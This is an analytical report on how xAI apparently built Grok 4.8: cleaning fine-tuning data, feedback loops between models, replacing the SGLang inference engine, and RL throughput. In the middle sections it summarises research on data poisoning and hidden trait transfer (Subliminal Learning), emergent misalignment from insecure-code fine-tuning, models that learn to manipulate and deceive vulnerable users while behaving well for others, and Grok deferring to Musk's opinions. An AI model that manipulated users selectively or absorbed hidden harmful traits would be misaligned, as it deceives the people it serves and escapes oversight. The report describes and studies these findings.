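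Cleaning should also remove benchmark questions, because a model trained on them may score well only by remembering them. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it removed common machine-learning datasets from the pretraining data for its model MAI-Thinking-1. The usual method searches for long runs of words that also occur in a test, so it misses paraphrases. A footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, by the coding company Cursor, explains that xAI's model was accidentally trained on an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave it an advantage on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench. Cursor could not say how large the advantage was. It left the result out of its comparison and removed the data for future models.

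The remaining examples need balancing because filtering changes the mix. Filters reject more examples in fields where answers are hard to check, so a set that began as half code may end as two-thirds code. Developers therefore set a share for each subject, difficulty level and answer length. Cursor trained its own Composer 2.5 as a coding specialist, but chose a broader mix for Grok 4.5 that included scientific tasks, research papers and other office work.

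Finally, engineers fine-tune two copies of a small pretrained model, one on the old data and one on the new, and compare them. If both models answer about 60% of 500 questions correctly, chance alone will often produce a three-point gap, so a two-point gain doesn't show that the new data is better. Engineers can also remove one filter at a time, since a filter that doesn't help may still be discarding good data. Even then, the results may not carry over to a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, which is too expensive to fine-tune dozens of times as a test.

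### How much cleaner data is worth

The enthusiasm for small, clean sets goes back to *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. In a side experiment with a smaller model, filtering answers from the website Stack Exchange for quality raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to sixteen times as many filtered examples did not improve it. *LIMA* did not show that a thousand examples can teach hard skills, because it measured how much people liked the answers, mostly to everyday requests.

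Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) tried something close to that in *s1*. They gathered 59,000 difficult questions with worked answers from a Google model, and picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on those 1,000 scored 50% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions. With 1,000 random examples it scored 37%, and with all 59,000 it scored 53%, one question better than with the selected set. So careful selection beat random selection. The full set did at least as well as the selected one, but training on it took over fifty times as much computing.

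Other results from 2025 suggest that correctness matters less than one would expect. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on long worked solutions that ended in wrong answers, and its accuracy was only 3.2 percentage points lower than with correct ones. Shuffling the steps of the solutions lowered accuracy far more. Guha and colleagues, who ran more than a thousand experiments for *OpenThoughts*, found that filtering out doubtful answers brought no significant gain. Picking better sources of questions and collecting several answers to each one helped more.

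These models already knew most of the mathematics from pretraining. They were learning how to set out a long argument, and a solution with a small error can still show that. The findings don't transfer to examples that teach a fact, a safety rule or a command that deletes files, because there the model has to learn the content itself. But they make it risky to assume that xAI's revision must have helped because it was extensive. RL may also override much of what SFT teaches. Microsoft AI credits the RL stage with teaching MAI-Thinking-1 to reason and respond.

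### Which feedback loop?

Neither EconoTimes nor 快科技 reports Musk using the words "feedback loop" on 10 November. The phrase could describe several things xAI might be doing, with very different consequences.

The feedback loop could mean that a model's own output goes back into the training data, along with its errors. It could also mean that each model helps clean the data for the next, which raises quality, or that users' reactions show xAI what to fix. Without the exact wording, it is unclear which applies to Grok 4.8. xAI's history doesn't narrow it down, because the company has reportedly used all three with earlier models.

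SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes the clearest precedent. xAI used Grok 4.5 to regenerate the SFT trajectories for Grok 4.6 across subjects and levels of effort, then filtered out problematic ones with "model-based checks". It also added selected model-written material to the supplemental training before SFT. xAI did not identify the checking model. If it was Grok 4.5, the problem of shared blind spots applies.

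Data also came from outside the company. Musk testified in a federal court in California that xAI had used OpenAI's models to improve its own, according to *Musk Admits xAI Trained Grok on OpenAI Models*, which cites a report in The Verge.

Aigazine, a minor AI news site, describes a weekly cycle for Grok 4.20 in early 2026 in which xAI would deploy the model, collect user feedback, train on it, and compare the old and new versions on live users before the next release.

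### When models learn from models

The best-known warning about the first kind of loop is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models lost rare material first. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

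A bell curve gives a simple example of the mechanism. Someone fits a curve to *n* measurements, draws *n* new values from it, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process. Each fit slightly underestimates the spread because a small sample seldom contains the extremes. On average, the variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* each round. With 100 values per round, 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds.

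In this example nobody keeps the old data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the damage was minor. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) proved for linear regression that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each generation's data replaces the last. If the data accumulates instead, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first value. Experiments with small language models gave similar results. The danger of collapse therefore comes from throwing real data away, and it is much lower for a company that adds synthetic data to a large human collection.

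Regenerating the SFT trajectories for Grok 4.6 sounds more like replacement than accumulation. But xAI did this at one stage of training, on a model already trained on trillions of tokens of other text. Grok 4.5 had also been through RL, in which tests and other checks identified which attempts had worked. This brought outside information into the loop, which the collapse experiments deliberately prevent. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) showed that selecting generated examples with a checker can prevent the decline, even if the checker is imperfect. A month or two of bad SFT data seems a more realistic worry for xAI than a gradual decline into nonsense.

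Filtering can also fail because training data can pass on a model's traits even when no grader reading it could find anything wrong. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of the lists. The second copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another version, the first model had learned harmful behaviour. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the model fine-tuned on the remaining data still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, against less than 1% for control models.

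The effect largely vanished when teacher and student came from different base models, and the paper includes a proof that a shared starting point makes the student drift towards its teacher. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 are reportedly the same size and probably shared a base, so hidden traits could have passed between them. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) mentions a new and larger base, and Grok 4.8 is larger again. In June Musk promised that the year's coming models would be trained from scratch, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). If xAI did this for Grok 4.8, Grok 4.7 could write its entire SFT set without passing on hidden traits. Visible habits, such as a fondness for certain phrases or a wrong belief stated outright, would still pass to Grok 4.8.

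### When a narrow fault spreads

Bad data can also damage a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. None of the examples concerned ethics or politics, yet the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a chosen set of open questions, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. The effect went away when the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on security, even though the assistant's answers were the same. The model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would give insecure code to users who hadn't asked for it.

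This result is uncomfortable for a company whose data contains so much real code, since real code is full of security holes. But every example in Betley's set was bad. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad answers for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and found that broad misbehaviour appeared only once the share of bad answers reached a threshold, which was between 25% and 75% depending on the subject. As few as 120 good examples were enough to undo it. In the million-example set above, the 5% of bad data before cleaning would be far below the threshold, unless the bad examples cluster in one task, so that almost everything the model learns about it comes from them. Averages over the whole set would hide this, which is a good reason to measure error rates separately for each task.

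### When a better model cleans, or users judge

*AlpaGasus* (Chen et al., 2023) provides direct evidence that a stronger model can clean a weaker model's data. ChatGPT graded the 52,000 machine-written examples in Alpaca, a popular fine-tuning set, and a model trained on the roughly 9,000 examples kept beat one trained on all of them. But Alpaca was notoriously poor to begin with. The gain from each further round of cleaning should shrink as the easy errors are removed, and the OpenThoughts results suggest that it may already be small for reasoning data.

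Training on user feedback works when users can tell what is good. Cursor is the best example, since programmers accept or reject its suggestions all day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), it reported that training on these choices produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Feedback causes problems when users' approval doesn't match quality. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users could be manipulated, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so average satisfaction would have hidden the problem.

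### Correcting errors and choosing views

So far "bad" has meant wrong, or harmful in ways nearly everyone would recognise. Musk has spoken of correction more broadly. In June 2025 he wrote that the next Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Claims Grok Has ‘Improved,' Chatbot Stirs Backlash with Controversial Responses*. xAI would then retrain the model on the result. Nothing connects this plan with the revision for Grok 4.8, which concerned SFT data rather than pretraining text. But both raise the question of who decides what counts as an error.

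The aim is easier to defend than its grandiose wording suggests. Training text does contain many mistakes, even where experts have supposedly checked it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in a standard test of knowledge had errors. Rewriting can also help. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of *Kimi K2* (2025), had a model rephrase factual text in ten ways and trained on each version once. Its test model answered 28.9% of a set of factual questions correctly, against 23.8% when it read the original text ten times. Musk can also argue that every developer already chooses its sources, so a model trained on "uncorrected" text inherits the choices of journalists, academics and forum moderators. He has argued that truthfulness is the best protection against dangerous AI. "The most important thing is for any AI to be truth-seeking," he said at the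 launch of Grok 4, according to TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New ‘Superhuman’ Grok 4 AI Update*.

Moonshot, though, checked that each rephrased text kept its original meaning, while Musk proposed changing the meaning where Grok judged it wrong. Outlook Business reports warnings from experts that wholesale rewriting could create new blind spots or strengthen fringe views, and asks how Grok would vet its sources. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, called the plan "straight out of 1984". The plan is also circular, because the model meant to find the errors learned from the text that contains them. It can catch contradictions and arithmetic errors, but it has no independent way to check historical events.

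Grok's record in 2025 strengthened the critics' case. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had pointed to examples of Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before it answered political questions. Days before Grok 4 launched, Grok had posted antisemitic comments on X, which Musk blamed on it being "too compliant to user prompts". If he was right, the fault lay partly in how Grok followed instructions, and correcting its sources would not have prevented it. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, is the closest thing xAI has published to a rewritten body of knowledge. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) reports 42 citations in it to Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum.

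A workable line separates correcting errors from removing viewpoints. Anyone who checks, whatever their politics, will agree that a crashing program or a date off by ten years is an error. Whether a tax is fair depends on values, so deleting one side's answers narrows the data without making it more accurate. Many questions fall in between, such as the effect of a minimum wage, and the honest correction there is often to record the disagreement. Selection can slant a data set even when every item in it is true. In the same month as the plan, Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning politically incorrect but true ones. A data set of only those would be accurate but lopsided. Musk also mixes claims about accuracy with claims about viewpoint when he praises Grok. He called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking", Axios reported, and earlier in the year he promoted Grok 4.20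 as the only "non-woke" AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*.

SFT can change a model's opinions with little data. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) used modest amounts of fine-tuning data to shift a model's results on political tests to the left or the right. xAI could cause either shift, deliberately or by accident, through a tiny part of a dataset it was otherwise correcting. Outsiders could distinguish a political shift from corrections if xAI published its grading instructions and the share of examples it removed on each topic.

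### Grok 4.8's data and the part played by Cursor

xAI has published neither. For Grok 4.8 it has not disclosed the size of the SFT set, who or what wrote the answers, how it graded them, or whether it looked for test questions. The announcement of Grok 4.7 was no more forthcoming. It covers the larger base, a longer RL run and training for Grok Bot, but not the SFT data, which makes the short passage on Grok 4.6 the most recent description.

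The largest known gap in the information about the fine-tuning data is how much of it came from Cursor. Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which shows how developers work, how AI agents act on their code and how the two interact. Musk said xAI added this data in supplemental training, between pretraining and SFT, so even for Grok 4.5 it is unclear how much of the SFT set came from Cursor. According to NeuronFeed, xAI also said it had invested heavily in filtering and curating its data for that model, but it gave no results to show what this achieved.

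SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to tbreak, a month before Musk expected Grok 4.8 to finish pretraining. xAI then had every reason to use more of this data, and Grok 4.8 was very likely trained on some of it. The data may be in the pretraining text, the supplemental training, the SFT set or the tasks for RL, and each would need different cleaning. Records of real work include abandoned attempts, insecure code that programmers accepted in a hurry, and good suggestions that they rejected. Such records can teach a model what programming is like when they are used as general training text, but if they go into an SFT set unsorted, the model also learns to imitate the failures.

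## Replacing SGLang for inference

Musk said xAI had also replaced SGLang, an inference engine. A good engine can produce the same answers faster and more cheaply, but it can't make a model smarter, and a faulty one can make the answers worse. How much xAI could gain from a replacement depends on how much time SGLang was wasting, and SGLang's developers had already removed a lot of the waste by 2026.

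### From prompt to answer

The engine first splits the prompt into tokens and runs the model over all of them together. This phase, called prefill, uses the chips efficiently because each parameter fetched from memory is used for thousands of tokens.

During prefill, the model calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in every attention layer. When the model processes a later token, it uses the key to calculate how relevant the earlier token is, and the value to take information from it. In most language models, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the engine stores them in a key-value cache in GPU memory instead of recalculating them for every new token.

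The next phase is decoding, in which the engine picks the next token from the model's probabilities and runs the model again with that token added. An answer of 1,000 tokens normally takes 1,000 of these steps in sequence. If the engine served one user at a time, the chips would read all the active parameters at each step to do a little arithmetic on one token. The engine therefore combines many users' requests in each step and applies the same parameters to a token from each. Every user still needs a separate cache, which grows with the length of the conversation.

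### SGLang's methods

SGLang uses continuous batching, a method its developers took from earlier engines. The engine revises the batch at every step, so a new request can take the place of one that has just finished. If it instead ran fifty requests together and waited for the last to finish, short answers would leave empty places in the batch.

SGLang's own main contribution was prefix reuse. Most engines used to discard a request's cache after answering it. *SGLang* (2023), a paper from a group mostly at American universities, introduced RadixAttention, which keeps the caches in a tree. Requests that begin with the same tokens share a branch, so the engine processes the standing instructions at the start of every chat once instead of repeating the work for each request. When memory runs short, the engine deletes the least recently used leaf. A counter on each branch tracks how many running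 requests depend on it, which prevents the engine from deleting data still in use. The engine also moves waiting requests with long cached prefixes to the front of the queue. This makes the best use of the cache, but a request that shares nothing with the others can wait a very long time, a problem the paper left open.

In the paper's tests on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, SGLang produced up to 6.4 times as much output as rival systems. It barely sped up chats with long answers, because decoding took most of the time and prefix reuse only shortens prefill. The 6.4 figure is mainly of historical interest. vLLM, the best-known rival engine, already had a partial version of RadixAttention, so the paper compared SGLang with an older vLLM release.

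Before each step, the CPU has to choose the requests, reserve cache memory and prepare the inputs. Overlapped scheduling saves time by having the CPU do this for the next step while the GPU is still working on the current one. In version 0.5.11, from May 2026, SGLang made overlap the default for speculative decoding too, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one step.

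SGLang can also divide a model's experts among many GPUs, as training software does, so that each expert processes a larger batch. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Separate machines handled prefill and decoding, so that one user's long prompt did not delay another's answer. Each group of eight GPUs processed 52,300 input tokens a second or generated 22,300 output tokens a second, or about 2,800 output tokens per GPU.

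These methods can interfere with each other. Until version 0.5.11, for example, SGLang could not reuse prefixes on the decoding machines when it ran prefill and decoding separately.

### xAI's history with SGLang

xAI adopted SGLang in August 2024, in a hurry. VentureBeat's *Grok-2 gets a speed bump after developers rewrite code in three days* quotes Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, who wrote that Lianmin Zheng and Saeed Maleki had "rewrote our inference stack from scratch using SGLang". Grok 2 mini became twice as fast overnight, and xAI could serve the full Grok 2, which needed several machines, at a reasonable speed. Babuschkin's "from scratch" evidently allowed for an existing engine, so the same words in the account of Musk's November posts leave open how much outside code remains in the new one.

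Zheng was one of SGLang's creators. A speaker biography on a Linux Foundation conference site describes an unnamed co-founder of LMSYS who led xAI's inference team and whose education and fellowships match Zheng's. While at xAI, Ying Sheng said in a talk, *Efficient LLM Inference with SGLang*, that the company used SGLang on more than 100,000 GPUs for production and research. When xAI released Grok 2's weights, it instructed users on its *Grok 2* page to run them with SGLang.

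Sheng has since become chief executive of RadixArk, a company built around SGLang, according to Pulse 2.0's *RadixArk Launches With $100 Million In Seed Funding*. The announcement includes a tribute calling SGLang "a crucial part of the infrastructure at xAI". xAI therefore knew the engine unusually well and could have adapted it. An SGLang developer's move to an outside company may have made owning an engine more attractive to xAI, but Musk has not given this as a reason.

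### What faster scheduling can gain

SGLang uses Python to handle requests and scheduling, but compiled GPU kernels do the arithmetic. As in training, a C++ replacement that uses the same kernels can speed up only the work outside them.

Suppose that each decoding step takes 10 milliseconds on the GPU and that scheduling takes another 2. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of Grok. If the GPU waits for the CPU, the step takes 12 milliseconds, and removing the scheduling entirely makes the engine 12/10 = 1.2 times as fast. If SGLang already overlaps the two, the step takes 10 milliseconds and the gain is nil. With *G* for the GPU time and *S* for the scheduling time, the time per step is

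*G* + *S* without overlap, and max(*G*, *S*) with it.

Overlap can't fully hide scheduling that takes longer than the GPU's work. If a small model needs only 1 millisecond on the GPU, a 2-millisecond scheduler makes every step last 2 milliseconds, and a C++ scheduler that needs 0.2 milliseconds would double the speed. When a model of 2.5 trillion parameters serves many users at once, the GPU's work usually takes long enough to hide the scheduling.

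The speedup from a software change can depend on how many requests the server handles at once. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4* compares two releases of SGLang from late 2025 on the same Nvidia chips. With four requests at a time, the newer release processed 907 tokens a second per GPU, 1.79 times the older release's 508. With 64 requests, it processed only 1.03 times as many as the older release. SemiAnalysis explains that Python scheduling and kernel launches take up a larger share of each step when there are few users, and that the newer release reduced the time they take.

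This is the pattern one would expect, but in the same results the time per output token with four requests was 9.2 milliseconds in both releases. That time should have fallen if less scheduling had shortened the decoding steps. The extra throughput probably had another source, perhaps a shorter wait before the first token or a difference between the test runs. So the 1.79 figure is poor evidence of what xAI could gain by moving its scheduler to C++.

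### The memory limit

Even perfect scheduling leaves the time it takes to read the parameters. Assume that a model has 100 gigabytes of active weights, or parameters, and runs on eight chips that can together read 64 terabytes a second. Then the chips can read the weights at most

64,000 GB/s ÷ 100 GB = 640 times a second,

and one user can get at most 640 tokens a second without speculative decoding. Each step takes about 1.6 milliseconds, which is less than the 2 milliseconds of scheduling in the example above. Very fast service for a few users is therefore where C++ would help most.

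The programming language doesn't affect the limit of 640 tokens a second. Engineers can raise it by storing each weight in fewer bits, spreading the model over more chips, or using speculative decoding. If speculative decoding let the large model produce an average of 2.5 tokens per step, the limit would rise to 1,600 tokens a second, before accounting for the time spent drafting and checking. Nobody outside xAI can work out the limit for Grok 4.8. IT之家 reported its total number of parameters but not how many are active.

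Long conversations add the cache to the reading. The table assumes 5 gigabytes of cache per user and keeps the other figures.

| Users in each step | Data read | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 GB | 1.6 ms | 610 | 610 |
| 10 | 150 GB | 2.3 ms | 427 | 4,270 |
| 100 | 600 GB | 9.4 ms | 107 | 10,700 |

(This flatters a mixture-of-experts model. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so a step with 100 users reads far more than 100 gigabytes of weights.)

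Without changing its software, a company could cut the number of users per step from 100 to 1 and truthfully announce that its answers arrived nearly six times as fast. Each chip would then produce 94% less. Any claim about speed therefore has to include how many users shared the chips.

One recent test shows how far a real system can be from the memory limit. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* reports that a single session on a rack of 72 GB300 chips reached 848 tokens a second in November 2026, up from 596 on the same rack about a month earlier. The model is small for its kind, with 16 billion active parameters for output, according to DeepSeek (2026). At one byte per parameter, the whole rack could in theory read them about 36,000 times a second. The test may have used only a few of the chips. If it used many, most of the time was spent on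 messages between chips and pauses between kernels, which better software can reduce. The 42% rise in a month on unchanged hardware suggests that there was room for such improvement.

### Keep, switch or own

xAI could have kept SGLang and replaced only the kernels that were slow for Grok. This is the cheapest course, and it preserves the help of outsiders. Version 0.5.11 of SGLang had more than sixty first-time contributors, and one of them supplied the fix for a security flaw. Nvidia works on the engine too. LMSYS thanked over twenty Nvidia employees by name for work on the GB300 in February 2026, and NVIDIA's *SGLang Release 26.06* describes the chipmaker's own package of the engine. Even Cursor, which SpaceX has since bought, appears among the contributors whom SGLang thanked in version 0.4.7.

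The drawback is that xAI would have to fit its changes into code that others constantly rewrite. SGLang also supports image generators, dozens of other models and several makes of chip, most of which xAI doesn't need. An engineer who wants to rearrange the cache for one model has to avoid breaking support for the others or maintain a separate version.

Switching to vLLM would have similar advantages and drawbacks. The developers of the open engines copy each other's best ideas, so a large, lasting difference in speed is unlikely. TensorRT-LLM makes more sense for a company that uses only Nvidia chips. Modular's *Choosing the right inference framework* notes that it builds on TensorRT, Nvidia's software for optimising trained models. Parts of it are also already in C++. But xAI would be replacing a project it knew from the inside with one its supplier controls.

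Owning the whole engine lets a company design the model and the engine together. DeepSeek is the best-documented case. Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*, reports that DeepInfer supports a single model and only two families of chip, one from Nvidia and one from Huawei. DeepSeek said it nearly halved the computation for prefill by running only the last 128 tokens of each prompt through the model's decoder layers. This works because DeepSeek gave the model separate parts for reading and writing, a design that the developers of a general engine could not have assumed. Other refinements bring smaller gains. For example, checking only the most likely guesses in speculative decoding raised output by an estimated 4% to 7%.

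Small gains still matter at xAI's size. If the company runs inference on 100,000 GPUs at an assumed two dollars an hour each, 5% more output per GPU would free nearly 5,000 of them, worth more than $80 million a year, which is enough to pay for a large team of engineers.

According to Riley, however, DeepSeek described its engine in April 2025 as an early fork of vLLM, meaning a copy that its engineers then developed separately. They could replace one part at a time and always had a working system. DeepSeek left the engine's cache management and load-balancing code out of the public release because both depended too much on its internal systems. Tailoring an engine to one company in this way reduces the help that company can expect from others. DeepSeek also said in 2025 that it lacked the staff to maintain a large open-source project.

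Outside help matters most when a model's design changes. In July 2026, LMSYS described how a model called Inkling broke three assumptions built into standard engines. For example, each of its layers applies a short filter over four neighbouring tokens in four places, and SGLang's developers had to write new kernels to make this fast. xAI benefits less from such work than most companies do, because Grok's design is secret and xAI has to write the support for each new Grok itself, whichever engine it uses. But without SGLang, it would lose ready-made kernels for ideas it borrows from open models. SGLang's licence lets xAI copy that code into its own engine, though its engineers would have to adapt and test it each time.

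Most of the work in building an inference engine is recovering from crashes, handling unusual requests and finding the faults that appear only with real users. The core is easier to build. LMSYS has published Mini-SGLang, a compact version of SGLang that keeps overlapped scheduling and the fast attention kernels and still performs well. xAI has had little time for the harder work. In May 2026, BestHub's *SpaceX Switches Large‑Model Training Stack from JAX to C, Claiming Ten‑fold Speedup* still listed rewriting inference as a future task, so the new engine was probably no more than six months old when Musk announced it.

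Owning its inference engine is a reasonable choice for a company of xAI's size. Replacing SGLang piece by piece would have been safer. If xAI didn't do that, the accounts of Musk's posts include no explanation.

### How a new engine fails

An inference engine can change a model's answers even when the weights and settings stay the same. Rounding can differ within one engine, as it can between two training programs, because a GPU may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the engine picks, and the two answers then diverge. A changed answer therefore does not prove a fault. In version 0.5.3, SGLang (2025) added a deterministic mode, which produces the same output every time. DeepSeek's engine can do this only on Nvidia chips, according to Riley.

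To find real faults, engineers give both engines the same fixed text and compare the probabilities for each token. They then compare the engines' scores on thousands of test questions. xAI has reported such a difference before, when Babuschkin wrote in 2024 that the Grok 2 models had become slightly more accurate as well as faster after the move to SGLang. If the weights had not changed, the old engine must have made small errors or used less precise arithmetic.

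Other errors are easy to see but occur only with a particular combination of model, chip and settings. In May 2026, SGLang released a patch with 12 fixes, most of them for one new DeepSeek model. That model had been producing garbled text on Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips when it decoded one token at a time, because SGLang incorrectly packed the scaling factors for low-precision numbers. SGLang has many users who can report such errors, whereas only xAI's staff and customers can find them in xAI's engine.

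Slow responses appear mainly under load. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals, the average time in the system is 1 divided by the difference between capacity and demand. A server that can handle 100 requests a second takes an average of 0.05 seconds per request when 80 arrive each second, 0.2 seconds when 95 arrive, and a full second when 99 arrive, so a test at 80 would miss the slowdown. Real engines also slow down when long prompts interrupt decoding, or when the cache fills up and the engine has to recalculate prefixes it has just deleted. The average can look good even when some requests are very slow, so engineers also record how long the slowest 1% take.

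The most serious faults mix up users' requests. An engine constantly reuses blocks of cache memory. If it gives a block to a new request while an old one is still reading it, or keeps an outdated record of what the block contains, one user's answer can draw on another user's conversation. The same SGLang patch fixed a related fault, in which recycled blocks kept old mappings and the engine crashed after about 2,000 requests. An internal check had detected the inconsistency and stopped the program, which was better than letting it continue. C and C++ do not check memory access automatically, so xAI's programmers have to add such checks themselves. They can also test for mixing by sending thousands of requests at once, each with a different secret word, and searching every answer for the other requests' words.

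### What xAI would need to measure

A fair comparison would run the same version of Grok on the old and new engines, with the same chips, number format and prompts. Both engines or neither would use speculative decoding, and xAI would have to tune SGLang as carefully as its own software.

| Measurement | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Tokens per second per GPU, with few users and with many | Shows whether the engine lowers costs, and at what load |
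| Tokens per second for each user, at the same loads | Shows whether answers arrive faster without wasting chips |
| Time to the first token, on average and for the slowest 1% | Reveals queues and slow prefill |
| Share of prompt tokens found in the cache | Separates better software from more repetitive test prompts |
| Differences in token probabilities and test scores | Shows whether speed came at the cost of accuracy |
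| Crashes and failed requests over several weeks | Shows whether the engine is ready for customers |

xAI does not appear to have published any of these. EconoTimes' account of the November announcement contains no speed figures for inference at all, not even a rough multiple like the one Musk gave for training in May.

Outsiders can time Grok 4.8's answers but have little to compare them with. Addy Osmani, a software engineer who writes about coding tools, cites an informal community test in which Grok 4.5 produced about 110 tokens a second. Grok 4.8 is reportedly much larger, so matching that speed could point to a better engine, but it could equally result from newer chips, fewer users per step or a small number of active parameters. Customers would learn more if xAI moved an existing model, such as Grok 4.7, to the new engine and announced the date. They could then see any overnight jump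 in speed, as they did with Grok 2 mini in 2024, and test whether the answers had changed.

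## Reinforcement learning on the new software

Besides serving customers, the inference engine produces every attempt that Grok 4.8 learns from during RL. A slow engine therefore delays training, and an inaccurate one gives the trainer misleading data.

### One cycle

At the start of a cycle, the engine uses the model's current weights to make several attempts at each task in a batch. An attempt can be a short answer or, for an agent, a long series of commands and their results. The engine saves the exact tokens it generated and the probability it assigned to each.

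A scoring system then grades the attempts using tests, known answers or a model as judge, much as engineers grade SFT data. SpaceXAI lists knowledge work, web development, computer-aided design and GPU kernel optimisation among the RL tasks for Grok 4.6.

xAI has not published the RL method it uses for Grok 4.8. In GRPO, a common one, the software takes each attempt's score and subtracts the average score of all attempts at the same task. The result is the attempt's advantage. If two of eight attempts succeed and a success earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

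The trainer then runs the model over each attempt and computes the probability of every token. It changes the weights so that tokens from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens from the others become less likely. Every copy of the engine then receives the new weights, which take up 2.5 terabytes for a model with 2.5 trillion parameters at an assumed one byte each. Each copy must also discard the keys and values it cached with the old weights.

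Each program's output is therefore the other's input. If the engine reports wrong probabilities, the trainer may calculate a wrong update. If the trainer saves the weights incorrectly, the engine's next attempts are worse, and the trainer then learns from those. Falling scores don't show which program is at fault. Engineers usually find out by running the suspect program with one they already trust, which is difficult for a company that replaces both at once. xAI could have first tested its new engine with the JAX trainer and its new trainer with SGLang, but it is unknown whether it did.

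### How much faster the cycle can get

Suppose that a cycle lasts an hour and that the engine spends 45 minutes of it, or 75%, producing attempts. If the engine becomes three times as fast, the attempts take 15 minutes. The other steps still take 15 minutes, so the whole cycle takes half an hour and is only twice as fast. If attempts take a share *f* of the cycle and become *k* times as fast, the cycle becomes

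1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

times as fast. With *f* at 75%, even an engine that needed no time at all could not make the cycle more than four times as fast.

| Speed of the attempts | Whole cycle, other steps unchanged | Whole cycle, other steps twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as fast | 2.0 times as fast | 2.7 times as fast |
| 10 times as fast | 3.1 times as fast | 5.0 times as fast |
| Instant | 4.0 times as fast | 8.0 times as fast |

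The last column is a good argument for rewriting both programs, since the faster one gets, the more the other holds it back.

Agents reduce the gain further because they spend part of each attempt waiting for a compiler, a website or something else outside the model. If 15 of the 45 minutes are spent waiting, an engine three times as fast shortens the hour to 40 minutes, a gain of 1.5 times. This probably matters to xAI, because SpaceXAI weighted the RL tasks for Grok 4.7 towards problems that take many hours.

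Long attempts also hold up the rest of the batch. Many developers therefore have the engine start new attempts while the trainer is still working on earlier ones, and load new weights into the engine only occasionally. This keeps the chips busy, but the attempts then come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained on them.

### When the trainer and the engine disagree

Even with the same weights, the two programs seldom give a token exactly the same probability. If the trainer gives token *t* the probability π and the engine gives it μ, their ratio is

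ρₜ = π(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens) / μ(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens)

where *x* is the prompt. In exact arithmetic the ratio would be 1, but the order of the additions affects the rounding, as *QaRL* (2026), a paper on RL with low-precision attempts, explains. In BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 and rounds, it gets 1, and if it adds another 0.003 it still has 1. If it first adds the two small numbers together, it ends up with 1.0078. Chips usually keep running totals at a higher precision than this, but they still round, and a large model has many layers in which the differences can grow.

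For a whole attempt, the ratios of all the tokens multiply, so their logarithms add up. Suppose that the two programs typically differ by 0.01 in the log-probability of a token, which is about 1%, and that the differences are random. Over 10,000 tokens most of them cancel, and the typical total is

0.01 × √10,000 = 1

A difference of 1 in the logarithm is a factor of 2.7, so the trainer's probability for the whole attempt may be higher or lower than the engine's by that factor. If a bug pushed every token in the same direction, the total difference would be 100 and the factor would have 44 digits. A small consistent error in a new engine is therefore much worse than ordinary rounding.

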